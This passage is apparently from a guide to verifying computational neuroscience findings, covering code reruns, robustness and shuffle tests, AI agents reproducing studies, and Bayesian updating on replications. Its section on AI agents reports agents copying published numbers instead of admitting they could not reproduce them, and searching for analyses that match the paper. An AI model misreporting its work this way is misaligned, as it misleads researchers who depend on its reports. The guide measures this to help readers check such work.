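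Mainen extracted 173 claims from the ten papers and verified about 28. Sixteen were results, all from two modelling papers, and the other 12 were statements about a paper's methods or scope that Mainen could confirm by inspection. Mainen had not yet tried to check about 125 of the remaining 145, although there was a clear way to do so. The total is low mostly because such checking takes a long time.

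### In a day: rerun the code

Someone else may already have run the code. In the CODECHECK scheme, a checker, who may be a volunteer, runs the authors' code on their data and publishes a certificate. If the results don't match, the checker talks to the authors, who fix the code or data so that the checker can try again (Eglen and Nüst, 2026, *CODECHECK*).

The standard for a certificate is deliberately low. Eglen and Nüst put it as "was the code reproducible once for someone else?" The checker confirms that the code produces the expected number of output files, but doesn't have to examine their contents or judge whether the code is valid. Other people can inspect both the files and the code. Eglen and Nüst say that the system is very easy to cheat. A certificate is therefore good evidence that the code is complete enough to run, but weak evidence that the result is right.

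They remark in their presentation that no attempt has failed so far. Authors can repair their code during the check, so this encouraging result doesn't mean that most published code runs without help. Common problems include missing instructions, missing software libraries and file paths that work only on the authors' computer.

A reader who reruns the code should compare the numbers it produces with those in the paper. If the program uses random numbers and the authors didn't record the seed, the reader should run it several times and check whether the published number falls within the spread of results. For example, if different seeds give anything from 56 to 63, a rerun that gives 58 instead of the published 60 is no cause for concern.

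A rerun may fail because of the reader's software. In one of the *eLife* papers, a model of dopamine in the brain, Mainen could not confirm three claims because a newer version of a plotting library had renamed a command. The simulations were fine, and changing one line in each script would have fixed the figures. The same paper also reported p = 0.012 with sample sizes of 12 and 13, while the log of an earlier attempt to reproduce the result shows p = 0.029 with sizes of 13 and 12. The conclusion is the same either way, but the swapped sizes give the authors a specific discrepancy to investigate.

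The best way to locate a fault is to compare intermediate numbers, such as how many trials remain after exclusions and each neuron's average firing rate. The first number that differs shows where to look. Telling a lab "I get 212 neurons after your filter and you report 240" is much more useful than telling them "your code doesn't work".

Rerunning a paper's code can reproduce its results exactly, including any mistakes. Bishop (2026), in *Trust in data*, gives an example from outside neuroscience. In a 2020 study, Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya tested whether research funded by the US National Institutes of Health used newer ideas than other research. They treated words and phrases in article summaries as ideas, dated each one by its first appearance, and shared their data and code. Bishop looked up individual articles and found that one about the sexual partnerships of African-American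 crack smokers counted as 22 separate contributions, through phrases such as "customer" and "close friend". The database had no entry for "crack", "cocaine" or "condom". Reading twenty rows of the data might have revealed this problem, which rerunning the code would never have done. Bishop has not yet published the full reanalysis, so it is unclear how much the problem affects the study's conclusion.

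### In the same day: try to break the result

Once the code runs, the reader can change one reasonable choice, such as the time window, the filter or the rule for excluding neurons. There are usually many alternatives. The review of EEG responses to mistakes found 163 combinations of core processing steps in 202 studies. Even studies with the same first or last author differed in these steps.

A reader who changes the analysis should choose the change before seeing its effect, and compare effect sizes as well as significance. Critics can fool themselves in the same way as authors. Suppose a finding is real, but each reasonable alternative analysis has a 10 percent chance of giving a p-value above 0.05. Someone who tries ten independent alternatives has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one non-significant result. The chance is lower when the alternatives overlap, but reporting only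 the non-significant result would still be misleading.

A reader can often add a simpler baseline in less than an hour. If the lab shared its tracking data, the reader could test the posture explanation for the rat decoder by predicting each turn from the rat's position and head angle.

The last test is to run the whole analysis on data for which the answer is known. Shuffling the turns should remove any real relationship, provided the shuffle keeps slow drift in place. One shuffle is not enough, because with 100 test runs a useless decoder will score anywhere from 40 to 60 about 96 percent of the time. The reader can repeat the shuffle m times, count the b shuffles that score at least as high as the real data, and calculate

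p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

If 27 of 1,000 shuffles reach 60, p is about 0.028. With only 19 shuffles, p could never be below 0.05.

An analysis that can never detect an effect will still pass a shuffle test. The reader can check for this problem by running the program on simulated neurons with a known effect. If their activity carries enough information to predict 80 percent of turns and the program still predicts only 50 percent, the program has a bug. For a simulated network, the equivalent tests are to halve the time step, which should leave the rhythm almost unchanged, and to remove the inhibitory cells that supposedly cause the rhythm, which should make it disappear.

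### How much of this can AI agents do?

AI agents can now do much of this checking, and several teams measured how well in 2026. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave agents the original code and data (*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, 2026). Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues withheld the code, so the agents had to rebuild each analysis from a description of the methods (*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, 2026). Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had an agent reproduce papers based on a US cancer registry (*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

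Only the fourth study used neuroscience data. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave agents eight datasets of recordings from mice, with their papers and code. The agents had to convert each dataset into a common format and use it to train a simple decoder.

| Study | Material | Success | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 54 social-science papers, with code | Every tested result correct in 78.0% of papers (Claude Code) or 35.8% (Codex) | Missing packages and unusable file paths, mostly for Codex |
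| Kohler and colleagues | 48 social-science papers, without code | 75–91% of the coefficients produced had the right sign | Vague descriptions of methods |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 cancer papers | 77.4% of 2,190 claims reproduced | Unavailable or revised data |
| Zhang and Branson | 8 mouse datasets | 11 of 48 runs passed every check | Wrong choices of neurons, trials or time steps |

These figures do not estimate how much published research is reproducible. Alizadeh and colleagues, for example, wanted to test the agents, so they used almost only results that people had already reproduced three times. Some of the numbers are also less impressive than they look. In the study by Kohler and colleagues, guessing that every coefficient was positive would have given the right sign 68 percent of the time. In the best case, though, more than 80 percent of the agent's coefficients were also within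 1.96 standard errors of the published ones.

The neuroscience figure is low partly because the test was strict. A run failed if a single measure, such as the number of trials or the decoder's accuracy, didn't match a solution written by an expert, and some mismatches came from defensible choices. But others would have ruined a study. In one dataset from mouse visual cortex, Codex was supposed to keep all the neurons. In three attempts it kept between 2.5 and 8.7 percent of them, using a different rule each time, and once left out the primary visual cortex.

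A good score can hide such an error. In another dataset, Claude Code averaged neural activity over 750-millisecond periods, which removed much of its fast variation. The decoder then scored higher than it did with the expert's version on four of the five variables, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the worse dataset.

Newer models and better instructions helped. In the best combination Zhang and Branson tried, an average of 91 percent of the agent's decisions were acceptable. Each run involved about 26 decisions, so if errors were independent, only about 9 percent of runs would be error-free. Errors probably cluster in the harder datasets, which would make error-free runs more common. Stronger agents have come out since and presumably do better.

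Asking another AI to check the work is not yet reliable. Two AI judges that were not given the expert's solution caught 28 and 56 percent of the mistakes that a human evaluator had found, and most of their warnings were false alarms. A second human expert flagged only 60 percent of the same mistakes, so the human standard was also imperfect.

How a person sets up the check also affects the answer. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the files. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63 percent and Codex's to 90 percent, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that they couldn't reproduce it. The wording of the request could also lead agents to search for an analysis that matched the paper. A reader should therefore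 hide the published results from the agent, as Kohler and colleagues did, and ask what the data show without asking it to confirm a result. Liu and colleagues let their agent read the papers but had a second agent check its methods.

Running the agent more than once also helps. When Kohler and colleagues repeated some of their tests, between 25 and 32 percent of the matched coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors between runs. Comparing different agents can also reveal gaps in a paper. In one case the authors had not explained how the data recorded political party, and one agent took the code 100 to mean Democrats, while another correctly chose 200.

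An agent's objections need checking as much as its confirmations. Liu and colleagues also had agents look for reasonable changes to an analysis that would seriously undermine a finding, and the agents flagged 55 of 579 findings. Experts reviewed ten of these objections, rejected nine and judged that the tenth needed further review. The reproduction agent had failed to reproduce 420 claims, and the team attributed 60 percent of these failures to problems with the data and only 11 percent to the agent's own errors.

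For now, an agent is probably best used to get old code running, try alternatives the reader has chosen in advance, and list every decision it made about trials, neurons and time steps. The reader can then spend their time checking those decisions.

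## How far should one lab's result change your mind?

Even after checking a paper carefully, readers often can't tell whether it is right. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives how much such a paper should change their belief. The rule is simplest when written with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 20 percent chance of being true has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

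posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

### The same result from two kinds of study

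Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent probability that activity in the rat hippocampus carries information about the animal's next turn. A lab then reports a positive result, meaning that its decoder predicted turns significantly better than chance.

In a clean study, the lab chooses its analysis in advance and records enough runs to have an 80 percent chance of a positive result if the claim is true (a power of 80 percent). The chance of a positive result if the claim is false is 5 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16, so a positive result raises the odds from 0.25 to 4 and the reader's belief from 20 to 80 percent.

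In a flexible study, the lab records fewer runs and tries several time windows and rules for excluding rats. It might report a positive result 60 percent of the time if the claim is true and 30 percent of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a positive result raises the odds from 0.25 to only 0.5, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 33 percent.

Two papers could report the same score and p-value but differ in how far they should change your mind. That difference comes mostly from how likely each lab was to get its result even if the claim were false. Readers can better estimate that likelihood by checking each lab's plan, code and controls.

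### Ioannidis's formula

Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same reasoning to whole fields in 2005. Let R be the number of true relationships that a field tests for every one that does not exist. R is then the prior odds for a typical hypothesis. If 1 − β is the power and α the false positive rate, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of (1 − β)/α. Turning the posterior odds into a probability gives the share of positive findings that are true, or positive predictive value (PPV):

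PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

For the clean study, R is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80 percent, as before. A positive finding is more likely true than false only if (1 − β)R is greater than α.

Ioannidis then added bias, u, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. Bias makes a positive result more common whether or not the claim is true:

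PPV = (1 − β + uβ)R / ((1 − β + uβ)R + α + u(1 − α))

If u is just 10 percent, the clean study's 80 percent falls to 59 percent. The flexible study corresponds to a power of about 46 percent and a u of about 26 percent.

A hypothesis that was very unlikely to begin with can remain unlikely even after a decent study supports it. Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. If the study has 60 percent power, a barely significant result raises the probability that a variant is involved 12-fold, but only from 0.01 percent to about 0.12 percent. A lab that searches thousands of neurons or connections for a few interesting ones has a milder form of the same problem.

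Competition also matters. Suppose five labs independently run the clean study of the rats and readers learn only that at least one of them got a positive result. The likelihood ratio is then

(1 − 0.2⁵)/(1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 4.4

and belief reaches about 52 percent instead of 80. Each lab may have behaved perfectly, but negative results that stay in a drawer weaken the positive one.

The formula follows from ordinary probability, but the title's claim that most findings are false depends on values of R and u that Ioannidis assumed. In his calculations, if a treatment has a 50 percent chance of working, a positive result from a well-run clinical trial has about an 85 percent chance of being true. The formula also treats every significant result alike, although a p-value of 0.0001 from a properly designed test is much stronger evidence than one of 0.04.

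### What a second study adds

After the flexible study, the reader's belief in the claim about the rats is 33 percent. The same lab then publishes a second positive paper, using new rats but the same pipeline. If the claim is false, whatever misled the lab the first time is still there and would probably produce another positive result. Suppose the chance of a second positive result is 90 percent if the claim is true and 70 percent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, and belief rises only to 39 percent.

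A strict replication by an independent lab might succeed 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 5 percent of the time if it is false. Success would then raise your confidence in the claim to 90 percent, and failure would lower it to about 5 percent.

| Second study | Positive if true | Positive if false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lab, same pipeline | 90% | 70% | 39% | 14% |
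| Independent lab, strict and large | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Independent lab, strict but small | 50% | 5% | 83% | 21% |
| Independent lab, new task and flexible analysis | 70% | 20% | 64% | 16% |

A lab's failure to repeat its own finding is much stronger evidence than a success, because the failure is more surprising. A small replication is still quite informative if it succeeds, but if it fails, the question remains open.

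A conceptual replication, which changes an important part of the experiment, can be less informative about whether the effect exists, because the new task may be to blame for a failure and the researchers may have had many ways to succeed. *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* argues for this reason that direct replications are better at establishing that an effect exists. It describes a marketing journal that favoured conceptual replications, where 26 of 30 published results closely matched the originals, a suspiciously high rate for the field.

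López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested the methods researchers use to declare a replication successful. At typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often did not provide enough information for a firm conclusion.

### What makes evidence independent?

In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier define two pieces of evidence as independent if most of the reasons why one might be unreliable do not apply to the other. This does not depend on how many authors or journals are involved.

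| What two studies share | How both could be wrong in the same way |
|---|---|
| Data | The five rats were unusual, or the recordings drifted |
| Code | One script mislabels some of the turns |
| People | The same analyst makes the same undisclosed exclusions |
| Assumptions | Both labs use a test that ignores slow drift |

Independence is a matter of degree. The ten labs of the International Brain Laboratory recorded different mice with different staff but used the same analysis pipeline. Their agreement is good evidence that a result isn't a quirk of one laboratory, but it does little to rule out a fault in the pipeline.

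A simple model shows how little further papers from the same group can add. Suppose 53 percent of pipelines like this lab's always give a positive result if the claim about the rats is true, and the rest do so 15 percent of the time. If the claim is false, 20 percent always give a positive result and the rest do so 13 percent of the time. These numbers reproduce the figures above for the first and second papers. Belief in the claim rises from 33 percent after one positive paper to only about 40 percent after five from the same group. Five equally flexible positive papers from independent groups would each have a likelihood ratio of 2, for a combined ratio of 32, and would raise belief to 89 percent.

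There is also a limit to how far a careful lab's results should change your mind. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates how a small chance of a shared failure affects the weight of many agreeing reports. In its main example, 1 percent of police line-ups are biased so that witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, regardless of guilt. No number of unanimous witnesses can then raise a 50 percent suspicion to 95 percent. Past a certain point, each further witness who agrees makes guilt less likely, because honest witnesses make mistakes and would rarely all agree.

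The same can happen with papers. Suppose a lab runs only clean studies of the rats, but there is a 2 percent chance that an error in its code makes every result positive. Starting from 20 percent, belief in the effect rises to 88 percent after two positive papers but falls to 81 percent after five. It falls because a real effect, studied with 80 percent power, would produce five positive results in a row only about a third of the time, whereas the error would do so every time. If the lab had reported four positive results and one negative, belief would be above 99 percent, since the error could not have produced the negative result.

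Repeating a measurement in the same lab is sometimes the better choice. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compared two positive reports from one instrument with one report from each of two instruments. They assumed that an unreliable instrument gives answers at random. If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive answer, then the single instrument provides more support whenever

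(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2

This happens when the instrument is probably unreliable and an unreliable one would seldom give a positive result. Two positive results in a row are then a good sign that the instrument works, so a lab worried about random noise can learn a lot by repeating its own experiment.

Claveau and Grenier object that an unreliable source is often biased in one direction, not random. In their model, a second positive report from the same source about the same prediction adds nothing. A faulty analysis pipeline is usually more like a biased source than a random one, so the case for outside replication is stronger than Bovens and Hartmann's result suggests. But Claveau and Grenier too found that two positive reports about different predictions of a hypothesis sometimes supported it less than two about the same prediction. They conclude that varied evidence is better only as a rule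 of thumb.

Data from real research mostly fit the rule. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity against the results of a large automated screen. Pairs of papers with shared authors reported the same direction of effect 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs with no shared authors. Yet when a claim had wide support only from a community built around a few central researchers, its predicted chance of matching the screen was similar to that of a claim from a single paper. This is a correlation, and the screen is noisy, but nobody involved in the screen had a stake in the published claims.

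Repeating an effect within a paper also seems to be a poor guarantee that other labs will replicate it. In *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, Kunert (2016) reanalysed the Open Science Collaboration's replications in psychology. Independent teams replicated 12 of 42 effects that the original authors had shown more than once, and 22 of 54 that they had shown only once. The difference could easily be chance, and the repeated effects came more often from social psychology, which had a lower replication rate. Still, if the extra experiments had been as informative as independent ones, the repeated effects should have replicated clearly more often.

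### Where can the starting number come from?

The 20 percent in the example is invented, but measured replication rates can help a reader choose a realistic figure. The two largest recent sources are the SCORE programme's *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* and the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative's *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), which covers laboratory biology.

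The Brazilian project recruited 56 laboratories to repeat published experiments that used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. A committee that had not seen the results rejected more than a third of the 143 replications, usually because the laboratory had departed from the protocol or used the wrong unit of analysis. That left 90 replications of 45 experiments.

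| Criterion for success | Social and behavioural papers | Brazilian experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Replication significant in the same direction | 49% | 20% |
| At least half of the separate replications significant | Not used | 22% |
| Researchers judged it a success | 51% | 42% |
| Replication's estimate within the original's 95% confidence interval | 39% | 29% |
| Original's estimate within a 95% interval from the replication | 29% | 44% |
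| Significant when pooled with the original | 75% | Not used |

These criteria measure different things. Pooling the original study with its replication gives the highest rate, partly because the original's positive result is then counted as evidence that it replicated. An original whose effect was real but exaggerated fails the next-to-last criterion. The Brazilian project's rate on that criterion is higher because it used a prediction interval, the range in which another study's result should fall, and this range widens when replications are noisy or disagree. The Brazilian replications were noisier than planned, which also made significance harder to reach. Among the 35 experiments whose replications had adequate power, 26 percent were significant in the same direction as the original.

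To turn a success rate into a share of true claims, a reader has to allow for replications that miss real effects and for false ones that succeed. Using the 90 and 5 percent from the strict replication above,

share of true claims = (success rate − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05)

A success rate of 49 percent then implies that about 52 percent of the claims were true, and a rate of 20 percent implies that about 18 percent were. The 18 percent estimate is probably too low, because many of the Brazilian replications had less than 90 percent power. The 33 percent in the rat example lies between the two estimates.

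These rates are for findings already published with a positive result. A reader who starts from one of them has in effect already counted the first paper, and multiplying by its likelihood ratio would count it twice. The reader also can't tell from these rates how plausible the hypotheses were before anyone tested them. A share of 52 percent could come from hypotheses with a 35 percent chance and flexible studies with a likelihood ratio of 2, or from hypotheses with a 6 percent chance and clean studies with a ratio of 16.

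The rates transfer only loosely to computational neuroscience. SCORE left out animal studies and simulations. The Brazilian experiments came from one country, dated from 1998 to 2017, and had to be cheap enough to repeat. Only the anxiety maze is close to neuroscience. A decoder that reads hand movements from motor cortex has a large effect and decades of similar results behind it, so the starting estimate should be higher than either project's rates. It should be lower for a new correlation between one brain area and one personality trait. *Neuroscience findings often can't be replicated* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that several foundational brain-imaging findings did not hold up, but a set of failures doesn't show how often findings fail. For an unfamiliar claim from recordings, 20 to 50 percent seems a reasonable starting estimate after one positive paper.

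### A separate belief for each rung

"The hippocampus plans the coming turn" contains several claims, and your confidence in each needs a separate update. The lowest rung on the ladder of claims is that the code gives the published output, and your starting confidence in that can be high. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that SCORE's analysts at least approximately reproduced 91 percent of social and behavioural papers with shared data and code. When the analysts had to rebuild a dataset from its original source, they precisely reproduced only about 11 percent.

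Where the check begins also matters. For *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) had teams check 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2 percent when they began with the authors' final dataset and 28.4 percent when they began with the raw data. A reader who has rerun only the last script should therefore be confident about that script, but less confident about the exclusions and processing before it.

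A replication raises belief in the effect, but it may not favour one explanation over another. Suppose a reader thinks that, if the effect is real, there is a 30 percent chance that the hippocampus is planning the turn and a 70 percent chance that it is registering posture or something else. A replication in the same maze would be equally likely to succeed under either explanation, so that split would not change. The reader's belief in planning would rise only because the effect itself is now more likely to be real.

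A third lab holds the rats' posture fixed to tell the explanations apart. Suppose the decoder has an 80 percent chance of still working if the hippocampus plans, a 20 percent chance if the effect has another cause, and a 5 percent chance if there is no effect.

| Claim | After the flexible study | After an independent replication | After the posture experiment also succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect exists | 33% | 90% | 99% |
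| The hippocampus plans the turn | 10% | 27% | 62% |

After the replication, the reader can be confident in the data and still think the lab's explanation is probably wrong. The SCORE paper makes the same distinction, noting that an original study and its replication may share a confound or a faulty measure. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* used a mathematical model of scientists choosing between competing theories and found that repeated confirmation did not ensure that they settled on the true one.

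For a simulation, the likelihood ratio depends on how easily a wrong model could have produced the same output. If modellers can adjust a network until it matches a known finding, a wrong model might succeed 80 percent of the time and a right one 95 percent. A match would then raise a 10 percent belief in the mechanism to only 12 percent. If the model instead correctly predicts a result that was not yet known, and a right model would do so 70 percent of the time and a wrong one 10 percent, belief rises from 10 to 44 percent. The argument over grid cells is largely about whether the trained networks were adjusted to match a known finding or predicted it.

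The broadest claim, that the finding holds in other mazes and other species, needs evidence from those settings. Until there is some, confidence in this claim should stay lower than confidence in the effect itself, because the claim implies the effect and so can't be more probable.

### Isn't the prior just an opinion?

Reasonable people can start with different priors, and no formula determines which is right. Ioannidis accepted that such assumptions are "considerably subjective" but thought they were still very useful for interpreting research. In practice, readers can try a range of priors and see whether the conclusion holds across it.

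| Prior | After the flexible study | If an independent replication succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 80% | 2% |
| 20% | 33% | 90% | 5% |
| 40% | 57% | 96% | 12% |

After the flexible study, one reader thinks the claim is probably false and another thinks it is probably true. After a strict replication, they agree for most purposes, whatever its result. When readers with different but sensible priors still reach opposite conclusions, the evidence is too weak to settle the matter.

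The likelihood ratio is also a judgement, and often a harder one. If the flexible lab's chance of a false positive were 15 percent instead of 30, belief after its first paper would be 50 percent; if that chance were 50 percent, belief would be 23 percent. A reader who is unsure how many analyses the lab tried should vary that chance too. Noticing which assumption the conclusion depends on matters more than the precise percentages.

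### Is it safer to believe nothing?

Reports of leaked test data and falsified images don't justify rejecting every new finding. Roughly half of the SCORE papers replicated by the usual criterion, so rejecting all of them would have been wrong about as often as it was right. According to the paper, the problem to solve is overconfidence, not failed replication in itself, because a field that takes risks will produce many false leads. Readers can also be overconfident when they are certain that a finding is false.

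Learning that a study is worthless should return your belief to where it started, but no lower. If a lab would have reported a positive result whether or not the claim about the rats was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim's probability stays at 20 percent. Even proof that someone invented the data would usually show only that the paper provides no evidence, because people can invent data for a claim that happens to be true.

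Extreme distrust also makes it hard to learn. A reader who gave the claim a prior of 1 percent would still be at only 27 percent after the flexible study and a successful independent replication. With a prior of zero, no evidence could change the reader's mind. A failed replication can also prompt too much distrust. The SCORE paper warns that a single failure doesn't show that the original was wrong, since the failure may come from chance, a flaw in the new study or an unnoticed difference between the two studies.

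### Acting before a replication exists

It is not always possible to wait for outside checks on a result. *Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research* points out that these checks may come too late to stop funders and policymakers from relying on an error. It describes a landmark social-science study that its authors retracted because of a coding error, after the lead investigator had received millions of dollars in funding based largely on the result.

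A quick search may show that someone has already tried to replicate or reproduce the result. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* is a free index of replication and reproduction attempts for more than 4,700 findings. Its coverage is incomplete, so a study's absence is almost no evidence about whether it would replicate.

If there is no replication, the decision depends on what is at stake as well as on the probability. Let B be the gain from acting on a true claim and C the loss from acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability that the claim is true is greater than

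C/(B + C)

Suppose a lab is considering a project that builds on the rat finding. The project would gain the equivalent of 100 weeks of work if the finding is real and waste 60 weeks if it is not. It breaks even when the probability that the finding is real is 60/160, or 37.5 percent, so at 33 percent the lab should not start. But it might run a replication first. The replication has a one in three chance of succeeding, after which belief would be 90 percent and the project would gain 84 weeks on average. Replicating first, and starting the project only if the replication succeeds, would therefore gain about 28 weeks on average before counting the work of the replication. The replication is worth doing if it takes less work than that.

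The threshold can also be very low. Suppose one lab reports that a brain-stimulation protocol sometimes causes seizures. If pausing the protocol delays work by one week and continuing could do harm equivalent to losing 50 weeks, a 2 percent chance that the report is right is enough to justify a pause. A surgeon deciding whether to implant a device based on one decoding paper should require a much higher than 33 percent chance that the paper is right, because the operation is hard to undo.

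Many decisions can also be split into stages. A lab that can't wait for an independent replication can spend a day rerunning the code, add the key measurement to an experiment it already plans to run, and commit the larger sum only if the effect appears in its own animals.
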